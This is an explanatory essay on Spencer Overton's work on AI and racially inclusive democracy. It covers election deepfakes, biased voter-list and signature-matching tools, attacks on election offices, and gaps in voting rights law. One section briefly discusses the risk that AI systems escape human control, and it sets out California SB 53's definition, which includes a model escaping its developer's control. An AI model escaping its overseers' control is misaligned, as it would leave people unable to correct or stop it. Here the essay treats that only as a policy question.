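# Spencer Overton on AI regulation, discrimination and elections

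## Overton's position and the risks he sets aside

Spencer Overton is an American legal scholar who studies voting rights, race and, in recent years, the regulation of artificial intelligence. He is a research professor at George Washington University Law School, where he directs the Multiracial Democracy Project. His thesis is that AI law should protect a racially inclusive democracy, which he also calls multiracial democracy. He uses the political scientist Steven Levitsky's definition of the term, a diverse country that protects the political rights of people of every group equally.

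According to *Spencer Overton*, a profile by the technology-policy center Silicon Flatirons, Overton was president of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a Black think tank, for nine years and held senior posts in the 2008 Obama campaign, the transition and the administration. The profile also lists four appearances before Congress between 2020 and 2023 on online disinformation and deepfakes (synthetic audio, video or images that falsely show a person saying or doing something). He came to AI through elections. In the Kettering Foundation's *AI Is Coming for Democracy*, a podcast interview from November 2025, he recalls the fake Facebook pages on which Russian operatives posed as Black Americans in 2016 and urged them not to vote. That led him to study Section 230, the federal provision that shields platforms from liability for what users post. He then turned to AI and democracy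 because few scholars had written about it, while others had already covered AI and race in criminal justice and employment. His project added an Emerging Technologies Initiative under Dhanaraj Thakur in January 2026 (Multiracial Democracy Project, 2026).

### From polarized voting to a goal for AI law

Overton makes his case mainly in *Overcoming Racial Harms to Democracy from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Iowa Law Review* that starts from how Americans vote. In 2016 Donald Trump won 58 percent of white voters and 8 percent of Black voters, a gap of 50 points. The gap between white and Latino voters was 39 points, as was the gap between white and Asian American voters. Other divisions were smaller: just over 30 points between Protestants and people with no religion, 13 between older and younger voters, 11 between men and women, and 4 between people with high and low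 incomes. Overton takes the figures from the political scientist Zoltan Hajnal and concludes that race shapes American voting patterns more than any other demographic factor. The comparison takes one trait at a time and stops at 2016, but it supports the point he needs, that a campaign can predict a person's vote better from race than from sex, age or income.

People of color made up 15 percent of the US population in 1960 and 41 percent in 2020, and demographers expect them to be a majority by 2050. A politician whose usual supporters are a shrinking share of the electorate can court new voters, change voting rules or district lines so that growing groups have less influence, or rally the old base with coded racial appeals. Overton thinks the last two options tempt many politicians. He cites Ashley Jardina, a political scientist who found that 30 to 40 percent of white Americans identify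 strongly with being white, and her work with Robert Mickey, which found that white people with more racial solidarity are more willing to support leaders who sidestep democratic norms.

Overton cites in a footnote Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik's finding that only 13.1 percent of their respondents would vote against a candidate of their own party for violating democratic principles. Tolerance for rule-breaking therefore extends well beyond white voters with a strong group identity, and the incentive Overton describes may owe as much to partisanship as to race. But the source of the incentive matters less to his argument than its effect. If partisans rarely punish their own side, and race predicts party, a politician can gain by keeping voters of another race from the polls and lose little support.

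Language models accept instructions in ordinary English, so people without programming skill, money or institutional backing can now cheaply produce large volumes of text, audio, video and code. Overton expects some of them to impersonate Black or Latino leaders, discourage voting, or attack the election offices of counties with large populations of color. He sees no reason why operatives who already use such tactics would decline a better tool. He also grants that the lower costs help grassroots groups register and mobilize voters. He establishes that AI makes both efforts cheaper, but whether it helps exclusion more than mobilization is an empirical question.

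The next step of the argument is that AI can do harm without anyone intending it. Developers train AI models on existing data, and the models reproduce its patterns. When this leads to worse treatment or worse outcomes for a protected group, lawyers and policymakers call it algorithmic discrimination. A related legal idea is disparate impact, which occurs when a rule or system that appears neutral burdens one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. An automated signature checker that wrongly rejects more mail ballots from Asian American voters than from others would have a disparate impact even if its designers never thought about race.

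Overton calls the second fault homogenization. Models tend to default to averages or dominant patterns, and so leave out minority views and needs. His example in the Kettering Foundation interview is Black Lives Matter. If most of the movement's demonstrations are peaceful and mixed, but news outlets mainly cover the clashes with police, a model that learns from the coverage will describe the movement in terms of those clashes. A more representative dataset would help, but in the Iowa article he warns that even representative data can entrench stereotypes and marginalize communities. He therefore wants designers to counter homogenization directly.

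Overton's definition of AI matters because much election software is old and simple. Some technologists would not count a program that matches duplicate names on a voter roll as AI. Overton uses the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. This definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It therefore includes software for voter-roll maintenance and signature matching as well as chatbots.

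Overton argues that people who build and deploy AI systems already make political choices, such as how many valid ballots a tool may wrongly flag. Where the law gives no direction, companies make those choices by default, and he sees no reason to think technologists are qualified to settle the future of American democracy. He therefore calls for "explicit goals for AI and the law that regulates it". The modest goal is to reduce bias. He also wants the law to prevent racial entrenchment and actively support a pluralistic democracy in which groups can form new coalitions, and he offers four principles for doing so. His most intrusive example is preclearance, which requires federal officials to approve a change in voting rules before it takes effect. He suggests that Congress apply it to AI-created maps and voting rules in federal elections.

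A reader could accept every factual step and still reject this last one, for example because they want the government to punish discrimination and fraud but otherwise leave the shape of the political community alone. Overton partly concedes this in the Kettering Foundation interview, where he says that homogenization is not a problem for someone who believes everyone should assimilate to one language, culture and religion, though it is for pluralists. Evidence that models flatten differences cannot show that the law ought to preserve those differences, and much of the disagreement over his proposals is about whether it should.

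His later work extends the argument from elections to government in general. In *Ethnonationalism by Algorithm*, an article in the Howard Law Journal (2026), he notes that 41 federal agencies had reported more than 2,100 uses of AI, including 351 classed as affecting rights or safety. Customs officers get automated risk scores for travelers and cargo, and the tax authority uses AI to help choose returns for audit. He sees in such systems a danger he calls digital ethnonationalism, the building of racial and cultural exclusion into the automated systems of public life. He applies the term both to deliberate use and to careless design with the same effect. This breadth is a drawback, because the term covers both an official with an exclusionary program and an agency that bought a poorly tested translation tool, and these problems call for different remedies.

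### Optimists and abolitionists

Overton also responds to optimists who think AI can make government more participatory and less biased, for example by making it easier for citizens to be heard. His response appears in *Analyzing the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence to Racially Inclusive Democracy* (Overton 2025), a keynote talk, and in a companion article for the *Utah Law Review*. He accepts that some tools could narrow gaps in turnout and make officials more responsive to communities of color, but he disputes that this will happen by itself. Over two decades, he writes, the Supreme Court has dismantled key voting rights protections while state legislatures have enacted a record number of voting restrictions. Political, racial and economic barriers like these make it harder for people to benefit from useful tools, and some of the optimists' proposals could widen racial gaps in political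 power.

In the Utah article, Overton says that even well-made AI rules cannot replace a modernized Voting Rights Act or justices willing to defend the right to vote. He thinks AI law can improve the odds through broad access to public AI infrastructure and strong rules on accountability. This position is more modest than the optimists' and harder to test, because any failure of AI to help could be blamed on the barriers.

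"I am not an AI skeptic or pessimist," Overton says in the Kettering Foundation interview. He uses AI tools himself and urges people to learn them. His practical examples include low-cost translation for about 28 million people in the United States with limited English and summaries of complicated local policy proposals for community groups.

Abolitionists want AI out of democratic life altogether. As Overton presents their case, principles and audits can make matters worse by giving companies that promise to follow them unearned respectability. He cites related arguments by two legal scholars. Vincent Southerland warns that community oversight commissions may legitimize police surveillance technology, and Ngozi Okidegbe warns that public participation in choosing algorithms can build unwarranted trust in them.

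Overton says he appreciates this view but rejects it for two reasons. First, some people in government and industry want an inclusive democracy and lack guidance on how to protect it. Second, politicians and companies will keep adopting AI to gain an advantage over their rivals, whatever the abolitionists say. Equipping willing allies may therefore achieve more than a call for abolition that nobody heeds. He allows that such calls can be useful as pressure, and that a different approach could be justified if companies and politicians consistently fail to act.

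This position rests on an assumption about who has leverage. The assumption is reasonable when a county election office wants to buy a fair signature checker but doesn't know what to ask for. It is weaker when the buyer benefits from an unfair tool, like the politician Overton describes earlier in the same article. Overton also doesn't say how long companies and officials should have, or how much failure would change his mind.

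### Loss of control and general AI

Other researchers and policymakers worry most about catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass casualties or comparable damage, including by escaping human control. Overton says very little about this. He writes in the introduction to the Iowa article that it does not deal with future AI that could become independent of human control, and that the implications of such systems for multiracial democracy are "speculative at best". He later uses the same phrase about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with a human's general ability to act and decide across many domains. He says the priority should be the harms most likely to arise from existing and emerging technology.

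Overton calls only the *implications for democracy* speculative. He does not estimate how likely loss of control is or say that governments should ignore it. In both passages he is limiting the scope of an article, and his stated reason is that researchers have not yet resolved many basic problems with the systems people already use, including racial harms to democracy. A brief search of his articles and interviews did not find a more extended critique of catastrophic-risk frameworks, though he may have made one elsewhere. Loss of control does not come up in the Kettering interview. When asked there which threat keeps him awake at night, he declines to pick a single one and then talks about homogenization.

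Even so, the passages do take a position on what AI is. Overton treats generative AI as a major advance in *narrow* AI, which completes specific tasks in specific domains. He cites the political scientist Andreas Jungherr, who calls AGI "largely fictional" and warns against letting grand visions of it distract from present uses. But one page earlier, Overton says generative models can perform a wide variety of tasks they weren't specifically trained to do. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the second fits current systems better. Developers now offer general-purpose agents that write code, operate other software and carry out tasks with many steps under little supervision.

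His examples of general intelligence include cooking a meal, cheering up a dejected colleague, riding a motorcycle and playing piano in a jazz ensemble. These also make an odd standard, because an AI system could do great damage without any of these skills. One that was very good at breaking into computers and poor at everything else could be dangerous if it stopped following instructions. So even well-founded doubts about human-like AGI do little to answer the worry about control.

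### What a catastrophic-risk law covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, shows how different the two sets of concerns can be in practice, though this comparison is not Overton's. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, eight months after the Iowa article appeared. It applies to companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The largest must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without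 meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

The signature checker that wrongly rejects more ballots from Asian American voters is far outside the act, even though it could decide a close election. Its vendor is probably a small contractor with no frontier model. The harm falls on thousands of people a little at a time, kills no one and has no obvious dollar value. The same is true of a chatbot that gives worse voting information in Spanish than in English.

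A legislature can divide its work among several statutes, and California addressed some of these harms in a 2019 law on deceptive audio and video in elections. The gap in SB 53 would become a real problem if a law like it were the only one left. That could happen if Congress preempted, or displaced, state rules on discrimination but kept rules on catastrophic risk. Overton's proposed racial audits leave the reverse gap, because a model could pass all of them and still help someone make a pathogen.

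People who put frontier risk first have a good reply to the objection that it is speculative. A biased voter roll does real harm to the people it wrongs, but a society can correct it after an election. The society may be unable to recover from a mass-casualty attack or a lasting loss of control over AI, so proof that such harm has occurred would come too late to be useful. Such a catastrophe would also destroy the conditions for any democracy, multiracial or otherwise.

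Overton's method gives this reply some force. His first principle is to anticipate harms before they occur, and GW Law's *Addressing Racial Harms in the Age of AI* (2024) lists the Iowa article under a working title that began with "Anticipating". Several of his examples were forecasts when he wrote, including AI-written cyberattacks on election offices in counties of color. He can answer that these forecasts extend tactics people have already used, whereas nobody has seen an AI system escape control and damage a democracy. That difference in evidence justifies more confidence about present harms, but it does not justify ignoring the other risks, because the attention a risk deserves depends on its size as well as on how sure anyone is about it.

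One can also put present harms first without using Overton's phrase. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a position paper from the civil-society group AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously. It objects only to the outsized attention that superintelligence and AGI receive while highly capable models already need governing. This argument for putting present harms first seems more defensible because it rests on urgency and doesn't require judging whether AGI is imaginary.

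Overton and advocates of frontier-risk rules want many of the same measures. Overton wants developers to submit systems for testing in realistic scenarios before deployment and to accept independent monitoring afterwards. He also wants outside audits and stronger protection for current and former AI workers who report problems. Advocates of frontier-risk rules also ask for testing, outside audits and whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. It does not require outside audits, but the largest developers must explain how they use third parties to assess risk.

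But tests for different risks find different faults, even when they follow the same procedure. An evaluator who checks whether a model can help build a weapon will learn nothing about error rates on ballots from different communities. Overton would have developers consult experts including voting rights specialists, campaign strategists and community groups, few of whom could judge a biosecurity test. A single statute could require both kinds of test, but it would have to name both and fund the people who know how to run them.

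## How AI could disadvantage voters of color

Part III of Overton's Iowa article describes ways AI could deprive people of color of a vote or a say in politics. Some are deliberate, such as a foreign agent posing as a Black activist or a troll flooding a county election office with paperwork. Others can happen without intent, when a tool makes more mistakes about some voters than about others. Overton has solid records of people committing the deliberate acts by hand and decent evidence that automated tools make unequal errors, but almost no measurements of votes lost to AI.

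### Targeted deception

Overton was first drawn to the subject by fake Facebook pages belonging to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran covert social media campaigns. One page, Williams & Kalvin, supposedly created by two Black men from Atlanta, ran a paid ad on Election Day 2016 calling for a boycott. According to Overton, the agency aimed 37 percent of its Facebook pages and about 38 percent of its ads at Black audiences, who made up 12.7 percent of the US population and accounted for nearly half of the clicks.

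All this predates generative AI. In the Kettering Foundation interview, Overton agrees that the Russians hired people to write the posts and find pictures online. He treats that episode and some cheaper domestic ones as precedents. In 2020, political operatives sent robocalls to 85,000 people in largely Black areas, falsely warning that police and debt collectors would get the details of anyone who voted by mail. In the last nine days before that election, Spanish-language YouTube ads falsely claiming that the Venezuelan dictator Nicolás Maduro supported Joe Biden drew more than 100,000 views in Florida.

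Generative AI makes such schemes cheaper and harder to spot. One Russian operation against Americans in 2017 cost $12.2 million, and a misused idiom could expose a fake account. Now someone who speaks no Spanish can produce Spanish video, audio and thousands of differently worded posts. Overton imagines a fake recording, released two days before a close election, in which Democratic leaders agree to phase out federal funding for historically Black colleges and similar institutions. Fake research papers and fake local news reports support the claim, and some voters who believe it stay home. Deepfakes also give people an excuse to dismiss real evidence. For example, if Black teenagers film a police officer killing their friend, people might claim the video is synthetic.

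The most direct evidence on whether such messages lower turnout comes from the 2016 election. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) studied about 13,500 people who used a tool that recorded the Facebook ads they saw in the six weeks before the election. The researchers matched these people to official turnout records and classed 59,771 ads as voter suppression. Non-white people in majority-minority counties of battleground states received significantly more of these ads than others did, even after controls for income, education and party. After the researchers balanced the groups on 35 characteristics, turnout was 65.89 percent among people who had seen such an ad and 67.75 percent among people who had not. Among non-white people in those counties, the gap was about 17 points, though with wide margins of error.

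These results support Overton's claim about who is targeted more strongly than his claim about how many votes are lost. The researchers counted ads for third-party candidates as suppression, along with boycott calls and false voting information. Turnout among people who saw the suppressive ads did not differ significantly from turnout among those who saw no political ads. The estimate of 4.7 million fewer votes nationally is 1.86 percent of about 250 million people, so it assumes that practically every American of voting age saw one of the ads. Kim and colleagues call the average effect small and urge caution about inferring causation.

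Overton first thought that ads would become more persuasive the more narrowly a campaign aimed them, for example at Latina soccer fans in Austin, but he now accepts research showing that the gains shrink after the first trait or two. He worries more about chatbots, because they can respond to a person's own reasons in real time and without tiring. He cites an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in a chosen conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, an effect that was still present two months later.

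Overton infers that someone could train a chatbot to do the reverse and spread racial distrust or discourage voting. That is possible, but the chatbot in the experiment used accurate evidence. Its subjects had also agreed to talk to it, whereas a propagandist would first have to get voters to talk to the chatbot.

### Tools that work worse for some groups

Homogenization can exclude people's views even when nobody means them harm. A legislator's office that uses a model to summarize public opinion may get the majority's view and miss what a smaller community wants. But the pattern doesn't always follow race. Overton cites work by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, who found that several language models were closest to the opinions of lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic groups, while OpenAI's models were closer to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. In a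 footnote, he acknowledges that some models may also underrepresent older and less racially diverse groups.

Language problems have a clearer link to race. People of color are just over 40 percent of the US population but more than 86 percent of those with limited English. Models are trained mostly on English text, and much of the online text in other languages is machine-translated from English, so the training data also includes poor examples of those languages. In January 2024, California's election chatbot could not answer some questions in Spanish that it answered in English. A Spanish speaker who asks it how to return a ballot may get no help and miss the deadline.

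Overton adds that other voters are harmed too. Where voting is racially polarized, a polling-place voice assistant that fails some Latino voters also reduces the influence of the Latino voters who did cast ballots, because their candidate gets fewer votes. The reasoning is sound, but his examples date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models handle Spanish much better, so the performance gap is probably now most serious for languages with little text online, such as Hmong and some tribal languages.

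Social media platforms use automated moderation to decide which posts and accounts to remove, and it can be too strict or too lax. Facebook's internal research found that Black users of Instagram in the United States were about 50 percent more likely than white users to have their accounts automatically disabled. An organizer who loses an account in October loses an audience just before the election. Facebook also put no warning on 70 percent of Spanish misinformation, compared with 29 percent of English misinformation, according to a study by the campaign group Avaaz, though the study was about the coronavirus rather than elections. In one test, deepfake detectors were 1.5 to 3 times more likely to label the faces of Asian or African women as fake than those of white men, so a platform could take down a genuine video of a Black woman running for office.

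Overton argues that people who fear surveillance will stay away from protests or keep quiet online. In June 2020, the data company Mobilewalla published an analysis that used AI to predict the race and age of the owners of 16,902 phones at the George Floyd protests in four cities. Police also used AI tools to follow demonstrators through their social media posts. Overton cites a survey in which 62 percent of respondents said government monitoring would make them less likely to discuss certain topics. But people's guesses about their own behavior are weak evidence of what they do, and the survey did not measure political participation by race.

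### Wisconsin's voter list

About one in ten Americans moves each year, and many don't tell election officials, who must still keep voter lists current. In *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance*, Morse, Orey and Bautista (2025) describe a dispute between advocacy groups that treat removals as disenfranchisement and others that complain the lists are "dirty". Overton's main evidence that list maintenance burdens voters of color is a study of Wisconsin by Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021), *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*.

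Wisconsin belongs to the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a nonprofit that compares member states' voter lists with driver, postal and other records. In October 2017 ERIC flagged 341,855 Wisconsin voters as possible movers. The state mailed them postcards, but only 6,153 people confirmed their address, and the state took the other 335,702 off the rolls. When some of them turned up to vote the following February, the state restored 12,133 registrations and listed most of the rest in special poll books. Voters listed there could sign the book to confirm that they still lived at the old address. Huber and colleagues sampled 60,145 people from these books and checked who went on to vote from the address that ERIC had flagged.

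They estimate that 2.7 percent of the white people in the books did so, and 6.5 percent of the people of color. Overton's figure of a 141 percent higher rate of wrongly flagged voters among people of color is the 3.8-point difference divided by the white rate.

The arithmetic is right, but the percentages are shares of people ERIC had already flagged, so they do not mean that 6.5 percent of Wisconsin's voters of color had this problem. A footnote in the Iowa article wrongly says that 9 percent of people who voted in Wisconsin in 2018 did so from a flagged address. That figure is a share of suspected movers who voted. Among all voters, the share was about 0.4 percent, or some 9,000 of more than 2.4 million.

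The true racial gap could be wider than 141 percent. The Guardian's *Rightwing group nearly forced Wisconsin to purge thousands of eligible voters* analyzed a later round of flagging and found that people in non-white zip codes were more likely to be on the list. If so, voters of color were more likely to be flagged, and their flags were more likely to be wrong. The 2.7 and 6.5 percent figures are also minimums, because the researchers could not identify people who had not moved but didn't vote.

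Higher turnout does not explain the gap. Among flagged people who voted, about 10 percent of white voters were still at the flagged address, compared with more than 21 percent of Black voters and 17 percent of Hispanic voters. The difference is about a third smaller when comparing people within the same municipality. Asian American voters had no significant disadvantage, although Overton cites a test in which name-matching algorithms did worse on common Asian American names.

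Everyone the study counted as a proven error managed to vote. Wisconsin had the special poll books, and it lets people register on Election Day. In most other states, federal law would have stopped officials from immediately removing these people from the rolls, and they would probably have gone onto an inactive list. Inactive voters can still vote, but they may miss official mailings and face extra identity checks.

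Huber and colleagues had expected apartment buildings and large households to cause matching errors, but controlling for these did not reduce the gap. They suspect frequent moves, since a person with several recent addresses leaves several conflicting records. The postcards also failed, because most people who had not moved never sent one back, so better notices might help as much as better software. List matching counts as AI only under the broad OECD definition that Overton adopts, and someone with a narrower definition would call Wisconsin a case of bad record-keeping. The disparity matters either way, but it is weak evidence about what newer AI would do.

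### Signature matching

In the 2020 presidential election, 43 percent of votes came in by mail or absentee ballot. Officials rejected 560,826 of these ballots, about 184,000 of them (32.8 percent) because the signature did not match the one on file. Some counties use software to make the first comparison. It measures features such as the width, height, symmetry and stroke direction of both signatures and calculates how likely they are to match. In many counties, staff review only the ballots that score below a set threshold. A voter's ballot goes uncounted when the software gives a genuine signature a low score, the reviewer agrees, and the voter doesn't or can't correct the problem in time.

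Overton expects these errors to affect some voters more than others. Vendors generally train their tools on English handwriting, which could hurt people who mostly write in another language, and the samples often come from outside the county that buys the tool. He reports accuracy rates between 74 and 96 percent, but the range comes from a press report and a 2015 survey of handwriting research. The algorithms in that survey scored 73.4 to 96.7 percent on different research databases, and the survey did not test election software on real ballots. The range also can't describe final decisions, because officials rejected only about 0.3 percent of mail ballots over signatures in 2020. If any county's software misjudged a quarter of genuine signatures, its staff must have overruled nearly all of the mistakes.

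Overton cites a Washington State audit of the 2020 election, which found that officials rejected Black voters' mail ballots over signatures four times as often as white voters' ballots. Native American, Latino, and Asian and Pacific Islander voters also had higher rejection rates than white voters. But Overton notes that only one county in Washington used automated signature matching, so the software can't explain the statewide gap. If anything, the audit shows how large a gap can arise when people compare the signatures.

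Overton grants that machines may be less biased than people when there are many signatures to check, but he answers that "bias is bias". That overlooks the choice an election office faces between software, people and some mixture of them. If software would cut a fourfold gap to a twofold one, rejecting it because it is still biased would mean that more Black voters lost their ballots. On the other hand, software trained on past rejections could learn to repeat them. Having software and people judge the same ballots, then comparing wrongful rejections by race, would show which does better. In *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues (2025) similarly call for bias tests, error monitoring and human review for both signature and voter-list tools.

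### Attacks on election offices

Local offices run US elections, and people of color are a majority in about 400 counties. Because race predicts party so well, an attacker who slows down a handful of these offices in a swing state could change a close result without altering a single vote. Overton describes several ways to do it:

- **Voter challenges.** An activist collects unreliable data about voters, matches it carelessly against the rolls and has software fill in thousands of challenge forms. Staff must deal with the forms, and eligible voters may have to defend their registrations.
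- **Records requests.** A single troll files thousands of requests for public documents, each worded differently and apparently from a different person. Staff answer them when they should be processing registrations.
- **Phishing.** A fake voicemail from a supervisor persuades a worker to hand over a password or open malware that disables the registration database.
- **Threats.** Fake videos and posts turn the public against election workers, who then quit or never sign up, and lines get longer.

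All of these have precedents. People who believed that the 2020 election was fraudulent flooded offices with records requests. Ruby Freeman, a Black election worker in Georgia, received so many threats after Rudy Giuliani falsely accused her of fraud that the FBI told her she was not safe at home. Someone also set up a fake Instagram account where she seemed to confess.

Asked in a Kettering Foundation interview why such attacks would fall on voters of color in particular, Overton points to earlier voter challenges aimed at counties where many of them live. According to the Iowa article, the Public Interest Legal Foundation, a conservative group, targeted 12 counties in Alabama and 19 in Mississippi. All 12 in Alabama and 17 in Mississippi had larger minority populations than the state average.

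The added danger from AI is easiest to see in this part of Overton's argument, because records requests and voter challenges do their damage through volume and don't require the attacker to persuade anyone. There is some sign that this has begun. Panditharatne and colleagues report that activists used AI systems to support voter suppression efforts in 2024, though the report's overview does not say how many voters this affected.

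### The 2024 elections and after

Generative AI mostly didn't disrupt the 2024 elections, although many commentators had expected it to. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that older influences, including politicians' own willingness to lie, mattered far more. They argue that this is mainly because voters are hard to persuade with any tool. Voters already have party loyalties, and a fake competes with many other messages for their attention. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, removing political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on turnout. Panditharatne and colleagues also think it would be an exaggeration to say that AI transformed the US elections,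 although campaigns ran misleading deepfake ads and foreign governments set up copycat news sites.

The result on removing ads and the findings of Kim and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Removing all political ads takes away those that bring people to the polls as well as those that keep them home, and the effects may cancel out. An average over the whole electorate can also hide a large effect on a small group, which is the kind of effect Overton is worried about.

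Overton responds to the reassuring findings by calling deepfakes "just the tip of the iceberg". In the Kettering Foundation interview, he says the media focus on them because they are easy to understand, and politicians because they fear being targeted. This is a good answer for election administration, since a study of persuasion cannot show whether a signature checker rejected valid ballots. Simon and Altay agree that the fuss about generative AI distracts from disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials, though they present these as bigger problems than AI, while Overton expects AI to make them worse. But his answer does little to support his warnings about impersonation, tailored ads and manipulative chatbots, which depend heavily on persuasion and fill about a third of Part III.

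Both reviews stop at 2024, and a brief search found no comparable study of the 2025 or 2026 elections. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2024 results are a poor guide where AI failed because the fakes were clumsy. They should be a better guide where it failed because of party loyalty and crowded feeds.

Voter lists are hard to study because access to records is limited. ERIC's membership agreement bars states from giving outside researchers the names ERIC flags. Huber and colleagues could study Wisconsin only because the state had put the flagged names in public poll books.

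## Election deepfake laws and voting rights law

On November 8, 2023, Overton testified about deepfakes before a House Oversight subcommittee. His written statement, *Testimony of Spencer Overton* (2023), argues that women, communities of color and religious minorities bear a disproportionate share of the harm. He cites a report by the consumer website Home Security Heroes, which found that 98 percent of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99 percent of those showed women.

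Overton sees fake sex videos of women as a harm to democracy because they can drive women out of public life. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who had briefly run a Homeland Security board on the subject, discovered at least three such videos of herself. After the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub criticized Prime Minister Narendra Modi, people shared a fake sex video of her more than 40,000 times, and she stopped writing. The broader studies he cites are about online abuse in general. One found that politically active women tweeted less after online attacks. These studies support his claim that abuse silences women, but they don't show how much deepfakes add to that effect.

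His examples involving race include a video that high school students made in Putnam County, New York, in which a principal appeared to say that Black students should be sent back to Africa. The school district disciplined the students, but the sheriff's office found no crime. Overton also describes a probable deepfake from the eve of Chicago's February 2023 mayoral election. In it, candidate Paul Vallas seemed to say that nobody used to mind when police killed civilians. Overton adds that Vallas lost, but Vallas finished first in that round and lost a runoff five weeks later, so it is hard to judge the video's effect from this example.

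The statement asks members of both parties to study the threats, decide what the federal government should do, and act, but it names no bill. Under questioning, according to the House hearing record, Overton called the proposed Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act "a good start" and said a law should have civil and criminal penalties, cover distributors as well as creators, and not make intent too hard to prove. Congress has since passed a different law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. It doesn't cover a fake recording of a candidate's speech or a false polling date.

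### Gaps in existing law

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 forbids voter intimidation. In *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl* (2023), a federal court in New York applied that ban to 2020 robocalls that warned Black voters that voting by mail would expose them to police and debt collectors. In his Iowa article, Overton says the ban might also cover a deepfake that threatens people with the loss of Medicaid if they vote by mail. He thinks it may be less effective against a lie that contains no threat, such as a message that voting is on Wednesday when it is on Tuesday. Yet such a lie could do more damage, because people who believe it would miss the election, while those who believed the robocalls could still vote in person.

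Some states ban deceptive election practices, but only a few of those laws are broad enough to cover deception online. The person a deepfake depicts might sue for defamation or emotional distress, if they can find out who made it and that person can pay damages. Platforms may claim that Section 230 makes them immune from suits over users' posts. Even a successful lawsuit compensates only the person depicted, not voters who stayed home because of the deepfake.

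The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause prohibits racial discrimination by government, but a plaintiff must prove that the discrimination was intentional. A county whose software wrongly rejects more ballots from Asian American voters has probably not violated the clause if nobody intended that result.

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act was supposed to help in such cases. Congress amended it in 1982 to cover voting rules that result in racial discrimination, after a Supreme Court plurality read the original text to require a discriminatory purpose. But in *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), the Court said that "mere inconvenience" does not violate Section 2 and told judges to consider how far a rule departs from standard practice in 1982. Overton objects that 1982 is a poor baseline for elections shaped by generative AI. He has a point, since nobody in 1982 used software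 to predict how changing polling hours would affect each party's turnout.

### The early-voting example

Overton shows how the gaps combine with a hypothetical in which a secretary of state moves extended early-voting hours from Thursday to Wednesday because an AI tool predicts the change will lower turnout among the secretary's opponents, most of whom are people of color. Overton thinks this would probably not violate Section 2 unless there was evidence of intentional racial discrimination. Voters would still have a late evening to vote, though a less convenient one. The official could also argue that the new schedule is generous compared with 1982, when most people had to vote in person on Election Day.

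An equal protection claim would fail if the official wanted to hurt the other party and merely knew that the burden would fall on voters of color. It would be stronger if the tool used race to choose the hours. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down voting restrictions in North Carolina because legislators had asked for data on voting practices by race and then restricted practices that Black voters used heavily. But an AI tool can get much the same result from addresses and past turnout without anyone asking for data on race, which would leave plaintiffs with far less evidence.

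The law has moved further against such plaintiffs since Overton wrote. On April 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6-3 in *Louisiana v. Callais* that Section 2 did not require Louisiana to draw a second majority-Black congressional district. Section 2 now imposes liability only when the circumstances support a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. The Court also treats partisan advantage as a race-neutral aim, so if a state says it drew a map to help a party, challengers must separate race from politics, for example with an alternative map that serves the state's political goals equally well. This is hard in the United States, where race closely predicts party.

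PBS Wisconsin reported that it was unclear how much of Section 2 remained after the ruling, and NOTUS reported that Justice Elena Kagan's dissent called the ruling the last step in a "now-completed demolition of the Voting Rights Act". The case was about district maps, but part of the Court's reasoning is not specific to them. The Court says the Fifteenth Amendment prohibits only purposeful discrimination, so Congress cannot enforce it by banning mere disparate impact. If judges apply this to voting hours, the secretary of state could cite a partisan motive as a defense. The effect on faulty signature checkers and voter-list software could be even greater, because their errors are usually unintentional.

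### Federal and state deepfake laws

The federal government has done little about political deepfakes. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission outlawed robocalls with AI-generated voices to mobile phones unless the recipient has consented. Political robocalls to landlines remain legal without consent, even with a cloned voice, and older people are more likely to have landlines.

Overton writes in his article that the Federal Election Commission had not yet acted. In September 2024, a few months before the article appeared, the commission declined to write a new rule on AI and said instead that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies regardless of the technology used. That ban covers candidates and their agents who falsely claim to speak for an opponent, so it doesn't apply to a foreign operative or an anonymous troll.

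Senators from both parties have proposed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban materially deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates, but Congress has not passed it. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, written before the elections to advise campaigns and AI developers, the lawyer Shapanka wrote that there were still no federal rules.

States have been much more active. Overton counted 19 state statutes in July 2024. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* listed 28 states with laws on political deepfakes in January 2026, and MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* listed 31 by July. These laws have passed with support from both parties, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*. Most allow a deepfake that carries a disclaimer, and many apply only in the 90 days before an election.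 Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive political deepfakes even if they carry a disclaimer.

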